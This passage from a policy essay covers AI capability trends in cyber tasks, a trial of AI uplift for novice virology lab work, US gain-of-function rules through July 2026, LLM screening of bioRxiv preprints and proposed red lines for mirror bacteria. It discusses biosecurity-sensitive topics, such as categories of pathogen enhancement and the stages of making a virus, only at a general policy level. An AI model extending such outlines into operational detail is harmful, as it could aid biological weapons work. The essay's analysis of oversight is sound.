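Progress looks much smoother on other measures of the same models. AISI also uses shorter cyber tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software tasks, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

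Even a steady doubling adds more each time. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows from one hour to eight in about 14 months, and the growth from four hours to eight happens in the last 4.7. If a harmful task takes eight hours, models can therefore seem far from able to do it until shortly before they can.

The trend has not held steady either. In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. Its February estimate was shorter, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even that faster trend. AISI does not know whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a new trend. Its estimates for long tasks are also weak, because only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more, and both models completed nearly all of them.

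The apparent speed of progress also depends on how many tokens evaluators let a model use. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. At the larger budget, the best models had a horizon of roughly 14 hours instead of two. A regulator who had seen only the tests with the smaller budget might think a danger had appeared suddenly, when it already existed for anyone willing to pay for more tokens.

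### High scores without a matching rise in harm

In biology, the strongest evidence that test scores can overstate real ability comes from a randomised laboratory trial. Language models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models would help beginners do practical work.

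Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety filters were off. The participants worked without guidance on five tasks that modelled the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

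The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial could establish so little because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Its designers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate group of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

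Measures of partial progress were more favourable to AI. On cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group did better on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

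As in the dispute about emergence in models, an all-or-nothing measure of people's success can hide gradual gains in the earlier stages, so the main finding doesn't show that AI gave no uplift. The pooled estimate is better evidence against a very large uplift, at least for these beginners using these models over eight weeks.

Several things seem to have limited how much the models' knowledge helped participants succeed. The models often produced incorrect genetic sequences, and beginners may lack the background to spot these errors. Much laboratory skill is manual and visual, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. During the study, the AI group also became less convinced that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped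 them.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. In other ways it probably understated what is possible, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and the models predate Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends repeating any test in which AI failed whenever a new model appears, and that advice applies to this trial too. If a few practical obstacles explain the gap between test scores and laboratory results, a tool that removed them could close the gap quickly.

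### Access can jump on its own

Danger also depends on how many people can use a capability, and that number can change suddenly. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that researchers had been able to generate fairly realistic faces for well over a year before websites let anyone do it with no technical skill. This wider access did not require a comparable advance in image quality.

The product was also useful for an existing form of deception. People who created fake accounts had often used photographs of real people, which investigators could trace with a reverse image search, but a generated face has no original to find. Someone reviewing the image research paper by paper would have seen little change when generated faces became easy for everyone to get, and because of the access ratchet, nobody could easily undo that change in access.

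Profit can produce the same kind of jump without any new product. If each voice fraud call cost a criminal $6 in time and equipment, and each fooled listener brought in $10 on average, the fraud would break even with a system that fooled 60% of listeners, as in the earlier example. A system that fooled 55% would lose 50 cents per call, while one that fooled 65% would earn 50 cents, giving every criminal with access to it a reason to make as many calls as possible.

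Access to the most advanced AI models increases most when a developer publishes a model's weights, its trained parameters, for anyone to download, run and modify. In mid-2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So a capability that companies offer only through their own supervised services can become available to everyone on the day another developer publishes the weights of a model that has it, even if that model is no better than those already in use.

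## How have biologists drawn the line in pathogen research?

Since 2004, US scientists and officials have tried several ways to identify the few pathogen experiments that need special control. Some rules name particular organisms, others describe results that researchers should not seek, and one grant condition set a numerical limit. All of them are hard to apply to a virus that becomes more dangerous in small steps.

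### Seven experiments of concern

In 2001, Australian researchers reported creating a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. They had been looking for a way to make mice infertile and did not expect this result. Later that year, someone mailed anthrax to journalists and members of the US Congress. Life scientists had much less experience with security questions than physicists and engineers, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), and these events forced them to catch up.

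A committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink responded in 2004 with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of experiment that experts should review before anyone carries them out:

1. showing how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. making a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
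4. making a pathogen spread more easily;
5. changing which species a pathogen can infect;
6. helping a pathogen to escape diagnosis or detection;
7. making a biological agent or toxin usable as a weapon.

Most of these entries give a direction of change but no amount, so an experiment that makes a virus spread 1% more easily belongs on the list as much as one that makes it spread ten times more easily. This does little harm if the list only triggers a review, because reviewers can approve the trivial cases, but they still have to decide how much change is too much. The list also depends on people foreseeing what an experiment might produce, and the mousepox researchers would probably not have put their own project on it.

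The committee wanted review to begin early because colleagues have often heard a researcher's results at meetings or in conversation by the time the manuscript is submitted. It preferred to let scientists govern publication themselves. The government followed up in 2005 by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which defined "dual-use research of concern".

Journal editors agreed in a joint statement that some information is too dangerous to publish, "though we cannot capture it with lists or definitions". In 2017, the National Academies found that editors still had no agreed guidelines on when to alter or reject a paper for security reasons.

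### The two influenza papers

The board's hardest case came in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

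In December 2011, the board advised both teams to publish their general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members feared that a hostile government or group could use the full papers to make a similar virus. They also wanted the US government to find a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

The board changed its advice in March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts and questioning the researchers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier's revision made clearer that ferrets which caught the virus through the air had not died of it. The board concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to cause harm, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. Officials had also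 failed to find a practical way to share the details with selected readers only, which made partial publication less attractive. Both papers appeared in full that year.

The board had learned more about the virus and lost one of its options, but it had not moved its line between safe and dangerous work. The six members who still opposed Fouchier's paper had heard the same evidence as the other twelve, so they probably disagreed about how to weigh the risk. Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference, so the disagreement also came very late, as the Fink committee had warned.

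The H5N1 manuscripts were among only six that the board reviewed between 2005 and 2012. The National Academies report that some people take the low number as a sign that there is little problem, while others suspect that dangerous papers go unnoticed. Nobody can tell who is right, because journals do not collectively record how many papers they reject or change over such concerns. The board's advice was also not binding. When it approved a 2005 paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, it suggested changes to the text, but *Science* published the paper without them.

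Withholding a detail can work when the reason for secrecy may be temporary. In 2013, researchers in California who had found what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin chose not to release its genetic sequence because no known antitoxin appeared to work against it. Later tests showed that existing antitoxins did work.

### Lists of agents and expected results

The H5N1 dispute also brought the term "gain-of-function research" into politics. In its broad sense, the term covers any research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, including much ordinary genetics. Later US policies narrowed it to studies of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* explains.

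The government issued its first rule in March 2012, the same week the board reversed itself. Three more followed, and they differed in whether coverage depended on what researchers were working on, what they expected to produce, or both.

| Year | Who had to act | Test by agent | Test by expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Federal agencies, for research they funded | 15 agents and toxins | One of seven effects |
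| 2014 | Universities and other institutions | The same 15 | The same seven effects |
| 2017 | Agencies considering new funding | None | An enhanced pathogen likely to spread widely in people and cause serious disease |
| 2024 | Researchers, institutions and agencies | A longer list for Category 1, none for Category 2 | One of nine outcomes for Category 1, an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential for Category 2 |

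The 2012 and 2014 rules covered a project only if it involved both a listed agent and a listed effect. A laboratory can check a list quickly, and two laboratories will nearly always get the same answer. But the agent list identified research by its starting pathogen, even though the danger depends on what the research produces. Researchers could make an unlisted virus more dangerous without falling under the rules, and none of the 15 listed agents was a coronavirus. In 2022, experts including faculty of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged the government to widen the range of pathogens it covered.

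Under the 2017 guidance, reviewers judged a project by the pathogen it was likely to create. In principle this suits gradual research, because the number of steps taken to reach the pathogen doesn't matter. But someone has to predict the result, and each applicant in a series can truthfully argue that one more small change will probably leave the virus below the line. The guidance used "likely" for both spread and severity, so reviewers could disagree about either.

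The 2024 policy from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, replaced all three earlier documents and used both kinds of test. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, told a Senate committee that year that it was a step in the right direction if agencies put enough effort into carrying it out. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who would have to apply the policy. The participants supported its aims, but some said that they "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also feared that two institutions would reach opposite conclusions from the same wording.

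The 2024 US policy on oversight of dual-use and enhanced-pathogen research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump stopped it with an executive order the day before.

### A tenfold limit

A numerical threshold might avoid the problem of vague words. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, tried one in a grant to EcoHealth Alliance. This New York non-profit studied bat coronaviruses and passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

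In October 2014, after a series of laboratory accidents, the government had paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. EcoHealth's project involved combining parts of different bat viruses, and in 2016 NIH asked whether the pause applied. NIH let the work go ahead on the condition that if any combined virus grew more than ten times better than the parental strain, EcoHealth would stop experimenting with it and send NIH the data.

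The effect of such a rule depends on what counts as the parent. Suppose a laboratory makes a virus that grows nine times better than the natural strain, then uses it as the parent of a second virus that grows nine times better again. Neither step breaks a tenfold limit, but the second virus grows 81 times better than the natural strain, and a third step of the same size would make the difference 729-fold. If the laboratory had to compare every version with the natural strain, the second step would have triggered the rule.

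NIH's condition referred to the "parental backbone strain", the virus that supplied most of the genetic material. This wording gives a fixed comparison as long as researchers keep building on the same natural virus. It doesn't specify which virus to use for comparison when the backbone is itself a modified virus.

The dispute was about measurement. In October 2021, Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told Congress that mice infected with one of the combined viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the parent virus, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this right away as the grant required. He added that the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

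EcoHealth replied that it had given NIH the relevant data in its annual report in April 2018. It also denied that the virus had passed the limit, arguing that the mouse tests had counted copies of the virus's genetic material rather than measured the growth of live virus, and that the early difference between the viruses had disappeared by the end of the experiment. The health department, NIH's parent body, was not persuaded. It suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and later barred it from federal money for five years, citing this failure among others.

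EcoHealth had a point about the measurements, since results can differ depending on whether you measure sickness, genetic copies or live virus. But a condition meant to give early warning is of little use if the grant holder alone can decide that an ambiguous result doesn't count. The rule should have specified which measurement to use and on which day, and required a report whenever the result was close.

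### The policy of July 2026

Trump's 2025 order called for a new policy. While agencies worked on it, NIH ended or suspended projects that met an interim definition. That definition, reproduced in a University of Maine notice, covered research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, and officials released it on 28 July.

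It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes:

1. making an agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting useful immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
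6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or restoring an eradicated or extinct agent.

A footnote places the creation of mirror organisms under the first outcome. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned for tighter control, points out that most of these outcomes were already in the Fink report. The seven effects in the 2012 rule have nearly the same wording as the current outcomes. But those effects applied to 15 agents and led to a review, while the current outcomes apply to any biological agent and can lead to a ban.

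Like the Fink list, the policy lists outcomes without specifying how large a change must be to count. Almost any change to a virus might alter which tissues it infects, at least slightly. The policy therefore adds a second condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Its examples include an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and the health system, and serious losses to trade in farm goods. This condition excludes trivial changes, but the hardest part of the judgement is still how to interpret "could" and "significant".

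The definition also doesn't say which version of an agent researchers should compare their work against. A laboratory that starts with a virus somebody else has modified could compare its work with that virus or with the natural one, as in the tenfold example. The second condition helps because reviewers can ask what the finished virus might do, regardless of how it was made. It helps less if they look only at what the latest change adds.

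### Prohibited and "potential" research

The policy has a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. It has the same seven outcomes and the same condition about serious consequences as the first, but differs in how probable the outcome is. The ban covers research that seeks one of the outcomes, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it. Research that "could potentially result" in one may still get funding after an independent review.

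Under a separate definition, research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. For projects that don't deliberately seek the outcome, a highly unlikely outcome requires no special review, a moderately likely one requires it, and a substantially likely one rules out funding.

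The policy gives no percentages for "non-trivial" or "substantial". If experts thought an experiment had a 15% chance of making a virus more transmissible, one committee might call that chance non-trivial and send the proposal for review, while another might call it substantial and reject the proposal.

Researchers first judge whether their project falls into either category and confirm their judgement in writing. If it might, they and a committee at their institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, they must then produce a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it will not become dangerous gain-of-function research. A single government-wide panel reviews this material and advises the agency, normally within 90 days. The panel may also check up to a quarter of the declarations that work did not qualify.

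Two passages in the policy will probably cause trouble. By definition, the mitigation plan is not a plan for allowing potential dangerous gain-of-function research, yet the policy elsewhere permits that research after review. A footnote also says reviewers should weigh the benefits of medical countermeasures against the possible harm, but it is unclear whether a large enough benefit could take a project out of the banned category or whether benefits matter only for work under review.

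### The duty to keep looking and to stop

The duty to reassess projects continuously is the part of the policy best suited to gradual research. A researcher may begin with a harmless project and find after six months that the virus is changing in an unexpected way. If the project now falls into the "potential" category, the researcher must stop, analyse the risks and tell the funding agency. Projects that have already passed review must also stop if their risk increases, and the institution must check them at least once a year.

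If the work may have become prohibited research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that fail to recognise and report such a change can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

Under this rule, the mousepox researchers would have had to stop when their mice died, even though nobody had foreseen the result. Researchers can stop dangerous work earlier than editors can, because editors see only finished work. But the rule relies on researchers to notice the danger, and they have the most to lose from noticing it, because stopping may end a project that took years to prepare.

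The penalties, however, encourage over-reporting, because an institution may lose five years of funding if it reports too little but only time if it reports too much. Cautious institutions will therefore probably report work that falls well below the policy's threshold. The extra reports could be worthwhile if they concern viruses that might start a pandemic, but they would be a waste if they mostly concern routine work.

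### Purely computational work

The policy does not prohibit research done entirely on a computer, even if it involves designing new forms of biological agent, unless a country, institution or person on a US list of concern is involved. If a proposal includes plans to use such a design to make or modify an agent, the ordinary rules apply.

This line is easier to apply than most others, because everyone can tell whether a proposal includes laboratory work. It also leaves much useful medical modelling unrestricted. But a design may improve through many small computational steps without triggering review, and somebody outside the federal system could then use it. The policy's definition of serious consequences includes information hazards, so its drafters evidently knew that information alone can do harm. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*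 notes that the White House will convene a group to watch developments where biology and AI meet, but the policy gives that group no power to stop anything.

The policy also has little direct control over privately funded research. Its ban covers only federally funded work, and according to the policy, extending it to other funding sources would take new legislation. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must still check all their research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report what they find.

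### Deadlines and guidance

Much depends on guidance that explains the policy's definitions. The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review panel and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions. Institutions have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to set up their own committees. Another passage in the policy gives departments 180 days to issue their implementation guidance, which may be why accounts of the timetable differ.

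NIH said in a July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects it had already flagged would remain paused until it set its own requirements. Its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described them as paused in early September. In August, NIH published a draft policy on laboratory safety, which its *Request for Comment* (2026) presents as a replacement for older guidelines on genetic research. This draft is not the guidance that the July policy requires. A summary of the July policy by the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, mentions no agency guidance.

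### Supporters and critics

Supporters think the government has finally banned work that was never worth the risk. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that some categories of research are too dangerous to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders should all answer for the risks they take. Wain-Hobson praises the "potential" category in particular, because no list could cover everything biologists might do.

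The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the boundary between prohibited and potential research is ambiguous, while the penalties are high. It fears that the ban will weaken preparation for future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

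Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter control for years, is worried about the new policy too. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that agencies could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the people who wrote the policy intended to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research.

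The dispute is partly about whether the dangerous experiments have any benefits that safer ones lack. Some critics suggest using less hazardous substitutes. Gillum and colleagues recount virologists' reply that substitutes often miss important features of the real virus. In August 2026, Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research in *The Baltimore Sun* as essential to detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. Wain-Hobson replied in *Headwinds and harm* that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and asked for one example of the dangerous kind leading to a test, drug or vaccine.

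Wain-Hobson's reply is a fair challenge when an experiment deliberately gives a deadly virus the ability to spread between people. It is weaker for the cases in between, because it assumes that we can already tell dangerous experiments from ordinary ones. The critics have the stronger argument there, since a vague definition is tolerable when it prompts a discussion with experts, but much less so when it determines whether someone loses five years of funding. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for deciding what falls under the ban. Such criteria would make decisions more consistent, though laboratories might adapt to them.

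### How many papers come near the line?

A test based on results covers far more research than a short list of agents, so it matters how many papers would need a closer look. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by screening bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents and related terms. The search matched 2,361 papers (4.5%), and they selected the most recent 1,000.

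Sharma and colleagues then asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to score each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine concerned dual-use research, three pathogens with pandemic potential, and the researchers devised the other five to identify risky technical detail. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3, which meant "moderate" evidence.

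By this standard, they flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. Of these, 114 met the dual-use criteria, 142 the pandemic criteria and 53 the technical-detail criteria. Some papers met more than one set of criteria, and 13 met all three.

The shares depend heavily on the cut-off. Even at a cut-off of 3, only 3.5% of the papers met the most common dual-use criterion, a change in the species that a pathogen can infect, and the shares fell steeply at higher scores. No US policy uses this scale, so the 23.2% figure doesn't measure how many papers would break a rule.

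The researchers scored only papers that already mentioned a dangerous agent or a related term, so the share they found worrying, almost a quarter, doesn't apply to biology papers in general. If the 1,000 papers they scored were typical of all 2,361, the same standard would flag about 550 papers, or roughly 1% of the original collection. The 1,000 may not be typical, since the researchers chose the newest papers.

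Some of the flagged papers would probably not trouble an expert. One example in the model's instructions was a study comparing how well H5N1 strains from people, cattle and a mountain lion spread among hamsters. It was scored 3 for deliberate enhancement, enough for a flag, because differences between the strains implied that the virus could adapt. A bat coronavirus study with a legitimate public-health purpose also scored above 3 on several criteria. The system detects subjects related to dangerous research, and many people who study those subjects are trying to prevent outbreaks.

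As a check, the researchers scored 500 bioRxiv papers that the word search had excluded and 500 papers from a server used mostly outside biology. Both groups averaged close to zero, so the model could at least identify irrelevant work. It was less consistent on relevant papers. On a standard measure of agreement between repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, none of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, the usual minimum for firm conclusions, and only eight reached 0.67, which is acceptable for exploratory work.

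A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the preprints from the word search an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. The number of papers selected by a fixed cut-off would therefore depend heavily on which model scored them. The study also labels its fourth dual-use criterion inconsistently, as host range in one place and transmissibility in another. No panel of experts checked the scores on a large scale, and the models did not have the full texts, which would contain most of the technical detail.

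Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the flagged papers are dangerous or that anyone should have suppressed them. They suggest, among other things, that safety committees use such scores to decide which submissions an expert should read first. The scores seem good enough for that, since a mistake would usually waste some of the expert's time rather than stop a researcher from publishing.

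## Can a line be drawn before the dangerous capability exists?

The US rules on pathogens dealt mostly with experiments that laboratories could already do. Scientists are trying to agree on a limit for mirror bacteria years before anyone could cross it. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses.

### Why mirror bacteria worry scientists

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would have right-handed amino acids and left-handed DNA.

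Biological molecules often have to fit together to work, and mirror-image molecules fit ordinary ones poorly, much as a left-handed glove fits a right hand. The body's enzymes therefore break down mirror proteins poorly, so drugs made from them could last longer and provoke a milder immune response. The same properties would be dangerous in an organism that could multiply. Immune systems might fail to clear a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

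Researchers in the field were slow to see the danger. In 2018, the US National Science Foundation held a workshop on new projects in synthetic biology, where one idea was to create mirror cells. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalls in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* that none of the 80 or 90 specialists in the room thought this was a bad idea. The next year, the foundation awarded two grants for mirror-cell work, totaling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

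In December 2024, Glass and 37 other scientists concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be dangerous. They judged the technology to be at least a decade away. Two of them later estimated 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health, and pointed out that nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. They also doubted that safeguards built into a mirror bacterium would be secure, because someone could remove them.

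### Which earlier step should be off limits?

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* (2026) rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, so the danger would not build up gradually. That makes the dangerous outcome easier to identify than in voice cloning, but useful research leads towards it in small steps.

Sebastian Oehm signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he compares mirror molecules to ingredients, for which a method for building an ordinary cell from scratch would be the recipe. Different researchers work on each, mostly for reasons unrelated to mirror life, so the danger could come from combining separate lines of research as well as from gradual advances within one. Oehm thinks it would be a mistake to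 draw the line just before the final step, because even a slight breach would then put the world at risk.

The *Science* article did not say where the line should go instead. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article could be read as permitting everything up to the last easy step, or as forbidding anything that might ever help create the dangerous capability. The second reading has no natural limit, since "all biochemistry produces precursor knowledge". Two of the paper's five authors, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had also signed the *Science* article.

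Evans and colleagues discuss five possible stopping points. Two involve the ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins.

| Stopping point | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Making an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Stops progress earliest | Sacrifices useful research on ordinary proteins |
| Making a mirror ribosome | Leaves other work on mirror molecules free | Gives up a faster way to make mirror drugs |
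| Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or wall | Marks the point where one could speak of a cell | Comes very close to a mirror organism |
| Making a mirror cell that can reproduce | Scientists and the public both understand it | Few people would do the earlier work only to stop here |
| Making a mirror cell that can live outside the laboratory | Allows research on contained cells | Relies on safeguards that someone could remove |

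They do not endorse any of these, but suggest that the mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step for now. They think a good barrier must be clear and mark a difference that people care about. A US report on gene editing set an unclear barrier when it allowed editing only for "serious" disease, because people disagree about whether deafness counts. In research that mixes human and animal cells, a limit based on the animals' intelligence would not mark a difference people care about, because nothing important changes at any particular point on the scale. By contrast, the line between editing a patient's own cells and making changes that descendants inherit has held for 50 years.

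The mirror ribosome is a less clear barrier than Evans and colleagues suggest. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China, has been trying since 2016 to make a highly simplified version, which he expects would produce only short protein chains and small proteins. A regulator would have to decide whether that counts as a mirror ribosome. If it doesn't, the regulator would have to define how well a ribosome must perform to count, and researchers could approach that threshold in small steps. A proposal to let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes, but nothing resembling a whole genome, has the same problem because somebody has to choose a maximum length.

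### Acting now or waiting for a checkpoint

In a comment for *Nature*, Zhu (2025) argues that restricting basic research would be premature, like banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. Mirror molecules, he notes, are already candidate drugs for cancer, infections and metabolic disease, and could be used in medical sensors and to break down plastic. He supports a ban on creating dangerous organisms, but wants rules on the research leading up to them to develop as knowledge grows. He proposes a checkpoint when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts. Governments would still have time to act then, he expects, because a mirror version would be much harder to make.

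In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a 2026 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues reject this approach. They argue that there are few reliable early warning signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

Zhu has good evidence that mirror life is far off today. His group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components. But the current pace is weak evidence of how fast work would go after his checkpoint. Zhu expects a mirror ribosome to speed up drug discovery drastically by producing mirror protein chains in bulk, and it might speed up work on mirror cells too. If only three years separated the checkpoint from a mirror organism, governments would struggle to negotiate a treaty in time.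 The comparison with alternating current is also weak, because engineers can switch off a faulty power line.

In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a set of replies to Evans and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, a RAND scientist goes further, arguing that people who want to cause a catastrophe couldn't do the long and expensive basic research themselves, so responsible laboratories should avoid doing it for them. That would require a gap wide enough to keep mirror organisms out of such people's reach, even if it meant giving up useful applications. This is a serious objection to any line that only makes honest researchers pause. But it also gives a reason to stop work on ordinary synthetic cells, and the scientist doesn't specify how wide the gap must be.

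### How certain is the danger?

Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as feared. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics don't depend on chirality, so they should work on mirror bacteria. Zhu notes that some of a bacterium's sugar molecules are less uniform in handedness than its proteins, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do.

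These are reasons for doubt, but they don't show that mirror bacteria would be safe. The body might respond to a short chain and still fail to defeat a growing infection, and antibiotics for patients wouldn't protect wild plants and animals. Researchers can test some of the claims safely by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such work.

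Nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without making one, which the ban is meant to prevent, so the evidence will remain incomplete. This makes it hard to say what would justify lifting a ban. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 more people joined the call not to create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks, but they did not specify what would be convincing.

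The legal scholar Alta Charo warned at a National Academies workshop in September 2025 that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it is in effect a prohibition. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), she recalled that the organisers of a 2015 summit on human gene editing had advised a moratorium until there was "societal consensus", without defining it. She also described how badly worded bans on human cloning in the 1990s had covered laboratory work that their supporters never meant to stop.

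### What academies and governments have done

The workshop reached no common position. One speaker thought the mirror ribosome might be a red line, another wanted clear technical milestones at which work would stop for review, and a third thought it was too early to choose ways to reduce the risk. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define red lines well before mirror life becomes possible. Charo told the workshop that UNESCO's bioethics committee had drafted a call for an international moratorium on creating mirror cells, but that nobody could enforce it. The Carnegie Endowment is convening a working group to recommend where to place guardrails.

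The US government went further with its July 2026 funding ban. The first outcome on the policy's list is making an agent's effects more harmful, and a footnote to it reads, "This includes creation of mirror organisms." The policy doesn't define a mirror organism or name any earlier step toward creating one. The footnote also fits awkwardly there, because building a new kind of organism doesn't make an existing one more harmful.

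The footnote makes it very hard to get federal money for a project that aims to create a mirror bacterium, but it probably does little about the earlier steps. The policy disregards highly unlikely outcomes, and a laboratory making a mirror ribosome for drug production could truthfully say that its project was highly unlikely to produce an organism. But the U.S. Government must review the policy at least every four years, and could add an earlier line each time.

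### The 14-day limit on embryo research

For more than 40 years, embryologists have worked with a limit that was set before anyone could reach it. Embryo research is not a dual-use case, since the main objection concerns the treatment of the embryo rather than misuse of the results, but embryos develop gradually, as dangerous capabilities do.

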